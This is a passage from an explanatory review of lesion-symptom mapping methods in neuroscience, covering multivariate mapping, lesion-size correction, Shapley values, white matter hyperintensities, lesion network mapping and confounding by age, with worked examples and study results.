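where each region counts as 1 if it is damaged and 0 if it is intact. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 0, the model is right about every patient. A model that used only B would be wrong about five of them. The multivariate analysis therefore finds the right answer, but only thanks to those five. Without them, B would equal A1 + A2 in every patient, and the two models would fit equally well. No method can separate regions that are always damaged together.

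Mah and colleagues also applied a multivariate method to their neglect simulation, and it identified both of the true areas. They recommended that the field switch to such methods, but warned that these methods would need hundreds or thousands of patients and might still fail for functions with more than two locations.

The recommendation led to an exchange with the neuropsychologists Karnath and Smith, who had written a commentary on the study. Nachev, one of Mah's co-authors, replied in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* (2014) that anyone who uses strokes to locate a function needs multivariate methods, even if the function depends on a single region rather than a network, because the error comes from the shape of the lesions. He also argued against dividing the brain into a few large regions before the analysis. If A and B fall partly within the same large region, the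 error remains but no method can detect it. More finely graded test scores would not help either, because they do not change which voxels are damaged together.

Not all later simulations have supported Nachev's side. Moore and colleagues (2026) review several of them. In one, Pustina and colleagues found that a multivariate method was more accurate than univariate mapping. But Sperber, Wiesen and Karnath found about as much displacement with either kind of mapping, and Ivanova and colleagues also found that both could misplace a function.

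Moore and colleagues' own comparison helps to explain the disagreement, because the answer depends on what one measures. Their invented functions each occupied a sphere of 4.2 cubic centimetres. They compared univariate analyses with a multivariate method that keeps only a limited set of voxels in its model:

| | Univariate | Multivariate |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses that found anything significant | 79.8% | 63.0% |
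| Of these, share that touched the true region | 52.7% | 44.2% |
| Average share of the true region found | 24% | 15% |
| Average share of marked voxels outside the true region | 98.5% | 93.6% |

The multivariate maps contained fewer false positives but missed more of the target. Moore and colleagues also point out that large clusters tend to have displaced centres, so a univariate method may look worse on displacement simply because it marks more tissue.

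Both columns show poor results, and that seems more important than the difference between them. The best combination of choices that Moore and colleagues found for univariate mapping recovered 68% of the true region on average, but 84% of the voxels it marked were outside that region. Many of those voxels may have been close to the target, and a small sphere is a demanding test. Even so, someone who inferred a particular voxel's function from such a map would usually be wrong.

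More flexible models may do better. Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*, trained a neural network on 5,500 stroke images to learn which patterns of damage occur and to infer from them a hidden map of the tissue that a function needs. It outperformed univariate mapping and two common multivariate methods in all of their simulations, including those with fairly few patients, but it can't make up for evidence missing from the lesions.

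### Correcting for lesion size

A simpler proposal is to keep the univariate tests and correct for the size of each patient's lesion. Sperber and Karnath recommended this after it reduced the displacement in their simulations. Xu and colleagues object that the remaining displacement of 11.5 mm is large for a brain, and that one number, the lesion's size, can't contain enough information to correct an error that varies from place to place. Lesions that reach the cortex are usually larger than those deep in the brain, so the correction also makes it harder to find functions in the cortex.

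The 100 patients show how a correction can replace one error with another. If A1, A2 and B are equally large, we can measure the size of a lesion by the number of damaged parts, which is 2 for the first 60 patients, 1 for the next five and 0 for the rest. In every patient,

deficit = size − B

A regression of the deficit on lesion size and B therefore gives B a weight of −1, as if damage to B protected the patient. Damage to A1 does contribute to the deficit, but its correlation with the deficit is only 0.14 after controlling for lesion size.

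Something similar can happen with real data. In *How covariate control can bias our insights into brain architecture and pathology*, Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2026) mapped the test scores of 183 stroke patients with and without a correction for lesion size. The two maps for copying drawings hardly overlapped, and the correction removed almost everything from the map for selective attention. In both cases, it also produced areas where damage appeared to go with better performance. When they repeated the mapping with invented functions, the correction cut the median number of significant voxels from 584 to 11 without making them more likely to be in the right place.

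These results are evidence against the usual correction, which adds lesion size as a variable in a regression. A milder correction may be worth using, though it doesn't solve the problem. In Moore and colleagues' simulations, dividing each patient's lesion values by the square root of the lesion's volume worked best. Compared with no correction, this raised the average share of the true region found from 42% to 49% and lowered the average share of marked voxels outside that region from 97% to 94%.

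### Two parts that can replace each other

Collateral damage makes an irrelevant region look important. The opposite error occurs when two parts do the same job. Suppose that a system works as long as at least one of two parts is intact. Let v be its performance with a given set of intact parts:

- v(neither) = 0
- v(part 1 only) = 1
- v(part 2 only) = 1
- v(both) = 1

Removing part 1 from the intact system changes performance by v(both) − v(part 2 only) = 0, and removing part 2 also changes it by 0. A researcher who removes one part at a time will conclude that neither contributes, although the system fails when both are removed.

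The Shapley value avoids this. It comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Start with no parts, add them one by one, and note how much performance rises when each part joins. Then do the same for every possible order and take the average. For part i in a system of n parts,

Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(earlier parts and i) − v(earlier parts)]

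Two parts can be added in two orders. In either order, the first part raises performance from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each part's Shapley value is its average contribution across the two orders, which is one half, and the two values add up to the whole performance.

But suppose the system needs both parts. Whichever part is added second raises performance from 0 to 1, so each part again gets one half. The Shapley value identifies the parts that contribute, but it doesn't show whether they are interchangeable or both indispensable. Single removals do distinguish these cases, scoring each part at 0 if the parts are interchangeable and at 1 if both are needed, so it makes sense to use both methods.

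The main practical difficulty is the number of combinations. A brain divided into 41 regions has 2⁴¹ possible combinations of damaged and intact regions, or more than two trillion. Researchers who study patients have to estimate performance for nearly all of these combinations with a model trained on the lesions they have seen. In an artificial network, a researcher can produce any combination and measure the result.

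### Four methods on known answers

In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) tested the Shapley value on lesion data along with three other methods. They used the same 581 strokes as Mah and colleagues, but divided the brain into 41 Brodmann areas and decided in advance which one or two of them an invented function depended on. If x and y are the intact shares of two areas, performance was

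- x × y if the areas were synergistic, so that the function needed both;
- (x + y)/2 if they were redundant, so that one could partly stand in for the other;
- 2xy/(x² + y²) if they inhibited each other, so that performance suffered when the damage was unequal. If both areas were completely destroyed, performance was set to 1.

In a second version, each area counted as either damaged or intact. When the two areas were redundant, for example, the patient had a deficit only if both were damaged.

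Two of the methods were univariate. One correlated the damage in each area with performance, and the other compared patients with and without damage there. The third method trained a model to predict performance from all 41 areas and measured how much worse the predictions became when one area was left out. The fourth estimated Shapley values. Accuracy is the share of areas that a method correctly classified as contributing or not:

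| Invented function | Correlation | Group comparison | Prediction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, damaged or intact | 33% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Two synergistic areas, damaged or intact | 22% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Two redundant areas, damaged or intact | 39% | 47% | 98% | 93% |
| Two inhibitory areas, damaged or intact | 41% | 47% | 95% | 95% |
| One area, graded damage | 29% | 46% | 96% | 95% |
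| Two synergistic areas, graded damage | 19% | 33% | 53% | 59% |
| Two redundant areas, graded damage | 19% | 33% | 52% | 64% |
| Two inhibitory areas, graded damage | 23% | 45% | 79% | 94% |

The univariate scores are very low, since a method that marked no areas would score about 98% when only one of the 41 areas contributes. In the first row, the group comparison attributed the function to the correct area and to roughly half of the irrelevant ones. Correcting for lesion size raised its accuracy to 71%.

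The multivariate methods identified the relevant areas almost perfectly when each area was either damaged or intact, but did much worse when damage was graded and two areas worked together. In those cases they also marked many irrelevant areas, though they gave them little weight. When the two areas were redundant and damage was graded, the Shapley method assigned 19% of the total contribution to irrelevant areas, compared with 87% for the group comparison.

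The multivariate methods may be less accurate in practice. Each invented function occupied exactly one or two of the 41 areas that the methods analysed, so the study couldn't reveal the errors within large regions that Nachev had warned about. Zavaglia and colleagues also trained the multivariate models in two or three ways and kept the more accurate results. If they judged accuracy by the known answer, a researcher with real patients could not do the same. Noise also led the Shapley method to credit the wrong areas. For two redundant areas, each counted as either damaged or intact, the share it gave to irrelevant areas rose from 12% without noise to 53% at the highest noise level.

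In *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, a commentary on the study, Sperber and Umarova (2024) tried a similar test on 180 patients of their own. They used a regression method called Lasso, which sets the weights of most regions to zero. When they simulated a deficit that came from one region, Lasso found that region almost perfectly. They then ran Lasso on real scores for attention and for copying drawings, using 100 random selections of 120 patients. The regions it identified changed drastically from one selection to the next.

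Sperber and Umarova suggest that there may have been too few patients, or that real deficits depend on many regions and much else. They also see a problem in principle, because a few dozen underlying patterns of damage account for almost all the variation across more than 900,000 voxels. If many regions are nearly always damaged together, any of them can predict the deficit, and a model may choose among them more or less by chance. Even when one model includes all the regions, an association doesn't establish a cause. Sperber, who had once recommended correcting for lesion size, now agrees with Zavaglia and colleagues that no such simple adjustment is enough.

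### Predicting a deficit and finding its cause

Fridriksson and colleagues, who want to use lesion-symptom mapping as an outside reference for language models, point out that multivariate methods can predict over 60% of the variance in the severity of chronic aphasia (loss of language after brain damage) from the location of the lesion. This is good evidence that location matters, but much weaker evidence that the maps put each function in the right place. In the invented example, predicting the deficit from damage to B would be correct for 95 of the 100 patients.

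Xu and colleagues tested this with the neglect simulation, in which the univariate analysis had identified the wrong lobe. They built maps from 70% of the patients and used them to predict the deficit in the rest. When one impaired and one unimpaired patient were picked at random, the univariate map assigned the impaired patient the higher risk 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the multivariate map. The univariate map therefore predicted the deficit almost as well, despite showing the wrong location. In a similar simulation of picture naming, the gap was wider, at 90% against 98%.

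*Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* (2026) suggests that choosing the model with the best predictions can even be a mistake. Walker, Kurteff and colleagues, including Fridriksson, invented a function that depended on two language regions and simulated scores for 109 stroke patients. Their method tests many combinations of regions, predicting the scores from the amount of damage inside and outside each combination. It keeps all those that predict clearly better than lesion size alone and about as well as one another. They compared the method with a standard multivariate one on ten sets of noisy scores.

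The standard method made better predictions, but in all ten sets with one brain atlas, and in eight of ten with another, the new method's collection included at least one combination that matched the true regions more closely than the standard method did. This was never the combination that predicted the scores best, and Walker and colleagues could identify it only because they had chosen the true regions themselves. For real patients, they recommend looking at which regions recur across the collection. In the simulations, most of the regions that recurred in over 70% of the combinations overlapped with the true ones, and the rest were directly next to them.

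## How much can diffuse damage say about where a function lies?

A stroke leaves most of the brain intact, so researchers can compare patients who have lost a region with patients who still have it. When damage is diffuse, there may be no intact group to compare against. This can happen with white matter hyperintensities, bright patches on certain MRI scans where disease of the small blood vessels has destroyed nerve fibres or the insulation around them. In *Impact of Strategically Located White Matter Hyperintensities on Cognition*, Biesbroek, Weaver and colleagues (2016) traced these patches in 167 patients of two memory clinics in Singapore. All of them had some damage in the forceps minor, a bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two frontal lobes.

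### Why scattered damage is hard to map

The same patients differed enormously in how much damage they had, from 0.5 to 139 millilitres. Someone with a lot of damage will usually have more of it in most tracts, which makes it hard to tell which tract matters. Suppose that the damage in two tracts, A and B, is the sum of the patient's overall severity, S, and something particular to each tract:

damage in A = S + a
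damage in B = S + b

If S, a and b vary independently, with variances of 9, 1 and 1, the correlation between damage in tract A and damage in tract B is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. When a test score depends only on B, damage in A will still correlate with the score 90% as strongly as damage in B does.

A regression that includes both tracts can separate their effects, but it needs more patients when damage to the tracts is correlated. If the correlation is r, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with no correlation. For r = 0.9 this is about 5.3, so researchers would need more than five times as many patients for the same precision, which is a good reason to pool data from many clinics.

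Diffuse damage also tends to be roughly symmetrical. Coenen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial distributions of white matter hyperintensities on brain MRI*, studied 3,525 memory clinic patients and classed asymmetric damage as unusual. A stroke often spares one hemisphere, so stroke patients can provide evidence that language depends mostly on the left. When both sides are damaged nearly equally, researchers can learn little from test scores about which side matters. Across the whole group, damage occurred in 82% of the white matter, but only 1.7% of the white matter was affected in at least 20% of patients. At most locations, researchers therefore have few patients with damage to compare with the rest.

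The injury extends beyond the visible patches. Petersen, Coenen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing cognitive performance prediction by white matter hyperintensity connectivity assessment*, predicted patients' test scores slightly better when they included the normal-looking tissue around each patch as well as the patch itself. A voxel that looks intact on the scan may therefore be damaged, which makes any comparison between patients with and without damage there less clear.

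Even a precise map of the damage would not show which regions were impaired, because white matter connects distant parts of the brain. *Long-range connections damage in white matter hyperintensities affects information processing speed* compared 36 patients who had moderate to severe damage with 34 healthy people. The patients had disrupted connections at the brain's hubs, which are regions with unusually many links to others, including parts of the frontal lobes, the insula and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The disruption was greatest for links 100 to 150 mm long. The comparison can't prove that the patches caused the disruption, but it fits the idea that a patch in one place can impair a region on the other side of the brain.

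### Evidence that location still matters

Biesbroek and colleagues tested whether the location of the damage helps explain patients' test scores beyond what its total volume explains. They measured the damage in each of 11 tracts and tested patients' memory, speed at visual tasks, and executive functioning, which covers abilities such as planning and switching between tasks. Age, sex and education explained 37% of the variance in executive functioning, and total volume explained another 3.9%. When damage in the anterior thalamic radiation, which connects the thalamus with the frontal lobes, replaced total volume, it explained 6.8% beyond age, sex and education, although this tract contained only 11% of the damage on average.

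The next table gives the variance that each measure explained beyond age, sex and education, and, for the measures of damage, what they still added when the model also included atrophy, or shrinkage of the brain:

| Measure | Executive functioning | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume of damage | 3.9% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Anterior thalamic radiation | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Forceps minor | 6.5% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
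| Atrophy | 18.4% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Total volume, beyond atrophy | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Anterior thalamic radiation, beyond atrophy | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Forceps minor, beyond atrophy | 1.7% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

Atrophy explained far more than any measure of white matter damage, and once the model included atrophy, damage in the two tracts no longer explained more than the total volume of damage. Patients with more damage in these tracts also had more atrophy, whereas total volume had almost no relation to atrophy after adjustment for age and other factors. The data can't distinguish between two explanations for the link between tract damage and atrophy. A common cause may both damage these tracts and shrink the brain, or damage to the fibres may make the connected cortex shrink. In the second case, adjusting for atrophy would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

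The results also do not establish that only these two of the eleven tracts matter. When Biesbroek and colleagues added one tract at a time to a model that already contained total volume, the anterior thalamic radiation explained a further 3.8% of the variance in executive functioning and the forceps minor 3.3%. The superior longitudinal fasciculus, which runs between the front and back of each hemisphere, explained 2.9% and narrowly missed the threshold for significance (p = 0.004 against a required 0.0038). A separate analysis of individual voxels, corrected for total volume, found a significant association with executive functioning in only 8 of the 10,291 voxels tested in the anterior thalamic radiation.

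Larger studies give better evidence. The largest pooled scans and test scores from 3,525 memory clinic patients in 11 groups. The researchers examined 20 tracts and found four in which damage was associated with poorer performance, independently of both the total volume of damage and atrophy. These were the left and right anterior thalamic radiation, the forceps major, which joins the two occipital lobes at the back of the brain, and the left inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus, which runs from the frontal to the occipital lobe. Because the study adjusted for atrophy, it is stronger evidence for an effect of location than the Singapore result.

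Coenen, de Kort and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic white matter hyperintensity locations associated with post-stroke cognitive impairment*, then chose these four tracts in advance and tested them in 1,568 stroke patients from nine other groups. They related the volume of white matter damage in each tract to scores for attention and executive functioning, processing speed, language and verbal memory, adjusting for total volume and for differences between hospitals. For each tract, they excluded patients whose stroke had damaged it.

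Coenen and colleagues found significant effects for only two of the four tracts. Each additional millilitre of damage in the left anterior thalamic radiation was associated with scores 0.175 standard deviations lower for attention and executive functioning and 0.197 lower for speed. Each additional millilitre in the forceps major was associated with a speed score 0.132 standard deviations lower. When total volume was the only measure of damage in the model, an additional millilitre anywhere in the white matter was associated with a reduction of about 0.01 standard deviations in either score. None of the four tracts had a significant effect on language or memory.

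This is a partial replication in a different kind of patient, which most lesion maps lack. But the study made 16 comparisons, one for each pairing of tract and ability, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Three were significant, while chance alone would produce 0.8 on average. The results also don't show that the left anterior thalamic radiation matters for attention and the right one does not. The estimates were −0.175 (standard error 0.065) for the left and −0.089 (standard error 0.071) for the right, so the two effects could easily be equal.

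Coenen and colleagues also entered the significant tracts into a Lasso regression together with age, sex, education, total volume and the size of the stroke. For attention and executive functioning, the left anterior thalamic radiation had a weight of −0.164 and total volume only −0.012. For speed, the weights were much closer, at −0.121 and −0.073. The large gap for attention and executive functioning is not decisive, because Lasso tends to give most of the weight to one of two closely related measures, and its choices can be unstable, as Sperber and Umarova found. The researchers also could not adjust for atrophy, and their atlas of tracts covers only 40% of the white matter.

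In a smaller study of 76 people with a first stroke in the left hemisphere, Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *The Additional Contribution of White Matter Hyperintensity Location to Post-stroke Cognitive Impairment*, put both kinds of damage into one model:

score = sum of (weight × stroke damage) + sum of (weight × white matter hyperintensity), over all voxels

A model can give each voxel two weights, one for stroke damage and one for hyperintensities. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the location of the hyperintensities helped to predict scores on a general test of cognition even after the model accounted for the location of the stroke. In some regions the stroke damage was significant a few months after the stroke but not a year later, while more of the hyperintensities became significant. Researchers who map only the stroke could therefore attribute some effects of older damage to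 the wrong place. But because Zhao and colleagues used only one overall score, they couldn't link any location to a particular ability.

Most of these studies implicate the anterior thalamic radiation, but they vary more in which other tracts they implicate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Strategic locations of white matter hyperintensities associated with the cognitive continuum*, studied 1,253 people aged 60 or over in rural China and found the most consistent associations in the right anterior thalamic radiation and in the corticospinal tract. The corticospinal tract carries commands for movement and was not among the four tracts from the memory clinics. The anterior thalamic radiation contained more damage than any other tract, which may partly explain why studies keep implicating it, since an effect is easier to detect where many people have damage.

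### What can one infer from such effects?

A measure that explains 6.8% of the variance does little to predict how an individual will perform. In the Singapore data, predicting executive functioning from a patient's age, sex and education gives a typical error of √(1 − 0.370) = 0.79 standard deviations. Adding damage in the anterior thalamic radiation reduces the error to √(1 − 0.438) = 0.75, or by less than 6%. Adding total volume instead reduces the error by about 3%.

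But a tract can be important and still explain only a small share of the variance, because that share depends on how much damage patients have there as well as on what the damage does. If nearly every patient has an intact tract, it explains almost none of the differences between them. For example, only four of the 167 patients had any damage in the part of the cingulum that runs to the hippocampus. Biesbroek and colleagues found no association between damage there and memory, and attributed this to the lack of damage, because other evidence shows that the tract is crucial for memory.

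For the same reason, a tract that explains more variance than another need not be more specialised for the ability in question. Showing specialisation would require a double dissociation between tracts, for instance for memory and speed, and the cohort studies fall far short of that. In Singapore, damage in the forceps minor was associated with executive functioning, speed and memory. A combined score for the four tracts from the study of 3,525 patients was related to all four abilities that the researchers measured. The effects also extend beyond cognition. *Tract specific white matter hyperintensities*, a study of behavioural symptoms in memory clinic patients, links damage in the anterior thalamic radiation, the forceps major and the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus to hyperactivity, and damage in the forceps minor to apathy.

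Such broad effects have several possible explanations. The tracts may carry signals that many tasks need, or damage to them may slow everything a patient does. Damage there may also be a sign of something else. *Amyloid pathology and vascular risk are associated with distinct patterns*, based on 3,132 memory clinic patients, found that the location of the patches differs between people with vascular risk factors and people with deposits of amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease. If amyloid damaged a particular tract and, separately, the hippocampus, patients with damage in that tract would remember less even if the tract had nothing to do with memory. Age can create associations in a similar way, but most of these studies adjust for it.

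So there is fairly good evidence that damage in some places goes with worse cognition than the same amount elsewhere. This suggests which damage is harmful, or at least a bad sign. Showing that the anterior thalamic radiation performs executive functions would also require evidence that damage to it impairs those functions selectively, and that the impairment comes from the damage to the tract rather than from the disease that caused it. Even then, because a tract connects regions, an ability impaired by cutting it may depend on the regions at either end, or on others further along the same circuit.

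### Lesion network mapping

Researchers have tried to use damaged connections to identify the regions they serve. In 2015, Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping, which builds on the observation that lesions in different places can cause the same symptom, perhaps because they all disrupt one network. To find that network, researchers place each patient's lesion on a normative connectome, a reference map of connections in healthy brains, and look up which regions are connected to the lesioned spot, so they don't have to measure the patient's own connections. They then combine the results from all patients with the symptom and look for regions that recur.

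Petersen and colleagues adapted the method to white matter hyperintensities in 3,485 memory clinic patients. They divided the brain into 480 regions and tracts, and gave each patient a score for each of them:

score = average strength of the connection between the region and the damaged voxels

They calculated one set of scores from functional connections, meaning correlations in activity between parts of the brain in 1,000 healthy people at rest. The other set used structural connections, reconstructed from scans that trace nerve fibres in 32 healthy people. A high score means that the patient's damage lies in places that are strongly connected to that region in a healthy brain. They trained models on some of the patients and tested them on others. The correlations between predicted and actual test scores were:

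| Information in the model | Attention and executive functioning | Processing speed | Language | Verbal memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and education | 0.312 | 0.239 | 0.404 | 0.305 |
| These and the volume of damage | 0.341–0.365 | 0.247–0.250 | 0.404–0.416 | 0.327–0.356 |
| These and network scores | 0.399–0.410 | 0.310–0.316 | 0.380–0.409 | 0.390–0.408 |

Petersen and colleagues tried both the total volume of damage and separate volumes for 64 tracts, so comparing the two directly tests how much location adds. Using separate volumes raised the correlation from 0.341 to 0.365 for attention and executive functioning and from 0.327 to 0.356 for verbal memory, but made no real difference for processing speed. Network scores did better on every ability except language. Petersen and colleagues describe this as a three- to sevenfold increase in what the scan adds to age, sex and education.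 The ratio is so large partly because volume adds so little, and every model explained less than 20% of the variance.

The network scores contain no information about a patient beyond the location of the damage, because the connectome is the same for everyone. They reduce thousands of damaged voxels to a smaller set of numbers by grouping locations according to their connections. The better predictions are evidence that this grouping is useful, and therefore that location matters in a way that tract volumes don't capture. The predictions are less direct evidence that the patients' networks were disrupted.

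Petersen and colleagues argue that the patches mainly impair attention and thereby affect performance on other tests, because lower scores went with damage connected to two networks that control attention. However, they compared 28 pairs of maps for different abilities and types of connection, and 26 of the pairs were significantly correlated. We should expect this if the abilities all depend on attention, but we might also expect it if the patches have a general effect, or if the method tends to produce similar maps for any ability. Patients whose damage was more strongly connected to the fornix, a tract important for memory, had better memory, which is particularly hard to interpret. Petersen and colleagues suggest that the damage may have cut inhibitory fibres. The result could also come from using averages, since a patient whose damage is concentrated near the fornix has relatively less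 of it elsewhere.

### Do all the maps look alike?

In January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a critique of lesion network mapping in *Nature Neuroscience*. Van den Heuvel had noticed that the published network for psychosis resembled the ones for addiction and depression, and then found much the same map in studies of migraine, insomnia, vertigo and other conditions. The group examined more than 200 studies and concluded that the method repeatedly samples one standard map of connections, according to his university's announcement, *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (VU Amsterdam, 2026). The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports that lesions in random locations gave essentially the same network.

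A simplified version of the method shows how this could happen. Let C_ij be the strength of the connection between places i and j in the reference map, and let p_j be the share of patients with a lesion at j. Averaged over patients, the value of the network map at place i is

map_i = sum over all j of (C_ij × p_j)

If the lesions are scattered evenly, p_j is the same everywhere, and map_i is proportional to the sum of all of i's connections. The map then shows the best-connected places in a healthy brain, whatever symptom the patients have.

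Fox and Shan Siddiqi, a psychiatrist who has used the method in more than 30 papers, reply that they already knew about this overlap and correct for it with specificity tests, which compare lesions that cause the symptom with lesions that cause other symptoms. If q_j is the share of comparison patients with a lesion at j, the difference between the two maps is

difference_i = sum over all j of (C_ij × (p_j − q_j))

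Comparing the two groups' maps cancels out the part that any scattered set of lesions would produce, and the remainder depends on where the groups' lesions differ. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their data with neuroimaging statisticians and concluded that the maps do contain information specific to each condition. Van den Heuvel does not think further testing can solve the problem, because all the networks still come from a single connectome.

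The equation supports Siddiqi and Fox on the narrower question of whether a map can be specific, because two groups with lesions in different places can have different maps even though C is the same. But it also shows why van den Heuvel is worried. Differences between lesions affect the maps only through C, so a study without a suitable comparison group may find little more than the general pattern of connections. Fox concedes that he and his colleagues had never published a clear guide to the analysis, and that readers could easily miss the importance of the specificity tests.

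Other researchers take positions in between. František Váša, who was not involved in the critique, points out that the maps are similar but not identical, and that comparisons with random lesions might isolate what is specific to a condition. He also mentions a 2020 study in which lesion network mapping failed to predict deficits after stroke. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, thinks the critique stands but that the shared map may itself be interesting. She and her colleagues found that maps based on symptoms also converge on a similar network for unrelated conditions.

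Cui, Zhu and colleagues made the comparison with random lesions in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (May 2026). They moved each lesion to a random place in the brain, keeping its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions, and repeated this 10,000 times. They counted a region as part of a symptom's network only if the real lesions were connected to it more consistently than the relocated ones were. A well-connected region therefore needed more consistent connections to the real lesions than a poorly connected region did.

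For 40 lesions that caused visual deficits, the method picked out the visual cortex and the visual part of the thalamus. For 43 lesions that caused amnesia, it picked out the hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex. It found nothing for 100 artificial lesions or for 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of conditions, although both sets had shown high overlap before the correction. These results are good evidence against the claim that the method can only reproduce the reference map. It also found nothing for migraine, but with only 11 lesions, either the published migraine network was an artefact or the sample could have been too small to detect it.

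Cui and colleagues also criticise the usual specificity tests, which compare the lesions behind one symptom with a large pool of lesions that cause many different symptoms. Such a pool is close to a random scatter, so the comparison can't separate closely related symptoms. They instead compared two forms of anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own paralysis or blindness. After they removed what the two maps had in common, what remained lay mainly in the motor system for paralysis and in the visual system for blindness.

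White matter hyperintensities cluster around the fluid-filled ventricles in nearly everyone, so randomly relocating them would make a poor comparison. The real patches would differ from the relocated ones whether or not they affected cognition. A fairer test compares patients with similar amounts of damage but different test scores. Petersen and colleagues' predictions come closer to this, because they depend on differences between patients who all have the same disease. A map that was identical for every patient could not have improved them. The critique applies more strongly to the next step, which is to conclude from a successful prediction that the impairment arises in the attention networks.

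## Can the effects of damage be separated from the effects of age?

White matter damage builds up with age, and so do other changes that lower test scores. An 80-year-old with extensive damage will usually be slower on a timed test than a 50-year-old with almost none, but there would be a gap even if the damage were harmless. Age is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the damage and the score.

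### How ageing can look like a map of function

Three causal links matter here:

- Age increases the damage.
- Age lowers scores by other routes. The brain shrinks, Alzheimer's disease becomes more common, and people slow down.
- Damage lowers scores. This is the effect researchers want to measure.

A simple comparison of people with more and less damage mixes all three. To see by how much, standardise each variable, so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and write

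score = b × damage + c × age + everything else

Here b is the true effect of the damage and c is the effect of age by other routes. If damage and age have a correlation of r, people whose damage is one standard deviation above average are, on average, r standard deviations older than average. Their scores differ by b because of the damage and by c × r because of their age, so

unadjusted slope = true effect + (effect of age × correlation of damage with age)

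Suppose that neither of two regions matters for a test, and that age lowers the score by 0.5. Damage has a correlation with age of 0.6 in region 1 and 0.3 in region 2. Without adjusting for age, the slopes of score on damage are −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30 for region 1 and −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 for region 2. With 1,000 patients, both would be highly significant, and region 1 would seem twice as important as region 2. A map of these slopes would only show where damage increases most with age.

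Damage follows age more closely in some places than in others. *Bayesian Lesion Estimation with a Structured Spike-and-Slab Prior* (Menacher, Nichols and colleagues, 2023) modelled how age affects the chance of damage at each of 54,728 white matter voxels in 38,331 mostly healthy people. The effect was concentrated in the deep white matter and around the ventricles. Elsewhere it was close to zero, although the method deliberately pulls weak effects towards zero. An analysis that ignored age would therefore tend to associate the tracts near the ventricles most strongly with any ability that declines in old age.

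Most of these studies adjust for the total amount of damage, but this does not replace adjusting for age. If age is the only thing that links damage in the two regions, a regression on total damage and damage in region 1 gives region 1 a weight of −0.18. Damage in region 1 would then look especially harmful even though it has no effect.

### What adjusting for age can do

A regression that includes age compares people of the same age. In the example, it would correctly estimate a slope of zero for both regions, but less precisely. As with two correlated tracts, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1/(1 − r²), where r is now the correlation between damage and age. This factor is 1.56 for a correlation of 0.6 and 2.78 for a correlation of 0.8. Including age also explains some of the variation in scores, which partly offsets the increase in variance.

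The harder problem is that age is a poor measure of the diseases that come with it. Suppose a hidden disease has an effect of −0.5 on the score, and age itself has no effect. If each pair among disease, damage and age has a correlation of 0.6, the unadjusted slope for the harmless damage is again −0.30. Adjusting for age reduces it only to −0.19, because among people of the same age, those with more damage still tend to have more of the disease.

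Alzheimer's disease is the most obvious candidate for such a hidden disease. *The Pattern of Cognitive Performance in CADASIL* reports that at least 40% of people with Alzheimer's also have vascular disease in the brain. *Amyloid pathology and vascular risk are associated with distinct patterns* covers 1,273 memory clinic patients. After correction for age and sex, those with amyloid deposits had about 0.28 standard deviations more damage than the others in the splenium (the rear part of the bridge between the hemispheres) and the posterior thalamic radiation. The difference was still about 0.10 after further correction for total damage.

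The forceps major runs through the splenium and is one of the four tracts in which damage was associated with worse scores in the pooled memory clinic data. Part of that association could therefore come from Alzheimer's disease, even among people of the same age. Vascular risk factors such as smoking and high blood pressure were associated with damage further forward in the brain, including in the anterior corona radiata. These risk factors could also harm cognition in ways that don't show up as white matter damage.

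### Adjusting for too much

Researchers could try to account for these other diseases by also adjusting for brain shrinkage. This helps if the shrinkage reflects a separate disease. But if the damage itself causes the shrinkage, the adjustment hides part of the damage's effect.

Suppose that damage affects the score only by shrinking the connected cortex. One standard deviation more damage increases shrinkage by 0.4 standard deviations, and one standard deviation more shrinkage lowers the score by 0.5 standard deviations. The true effect of damage is −0.20, but it appears to be zero after adjustment for shrinkage. Now suppose that damage is harmless and that shrinkage reflects a disease that also causes the damage. With the same numbers, the slope is again −0.20 before adjustment and zero after it. The unadjusted slope is correct in the first case and the adjusted slope is correct in the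 second, but no regression on scans and scores from a single visit can distinguish the two cases.

In Biesbroek and colleagues' Singapore data, adjusting for brain shrinkage changed the coefficient linking damage in the anterior thalamic radiation to executive functioning from −0.27 to −0.07, while the coefficient for total damage hardly changed, from −0.20 to −0.17. But the −0.07 seems to be on a different scale, because the tract still explained a further 2.2% of the variance, which requires a standardised coefficient of at least √0.022, or about 0.15, in size. The real drop was therefore probably smaller than it looks. For memory, the coefficient for the forceps minor went from −0.21 to −0.09 and was no longer significant.

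### Who ends up in the study

Most people attend a memory clinic because they have noticed a problem. This can distort the comparison even if researchers measure everything perfectly. Take 100 older people and suppose that white matter damage and Alzheimer's disease each affect 20 of them, independently. Damage lowers the score by 10 points and Alzheimer's by 20, and everyone with either condition goes to the clinic:

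| Group | People | Points lost | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 4 | 30 | yes |
| Damage only | 16 | 10 | yes |
| Alzheimer's only | 16 | 20 | yes |
| Neither | 64 | 0 | no |

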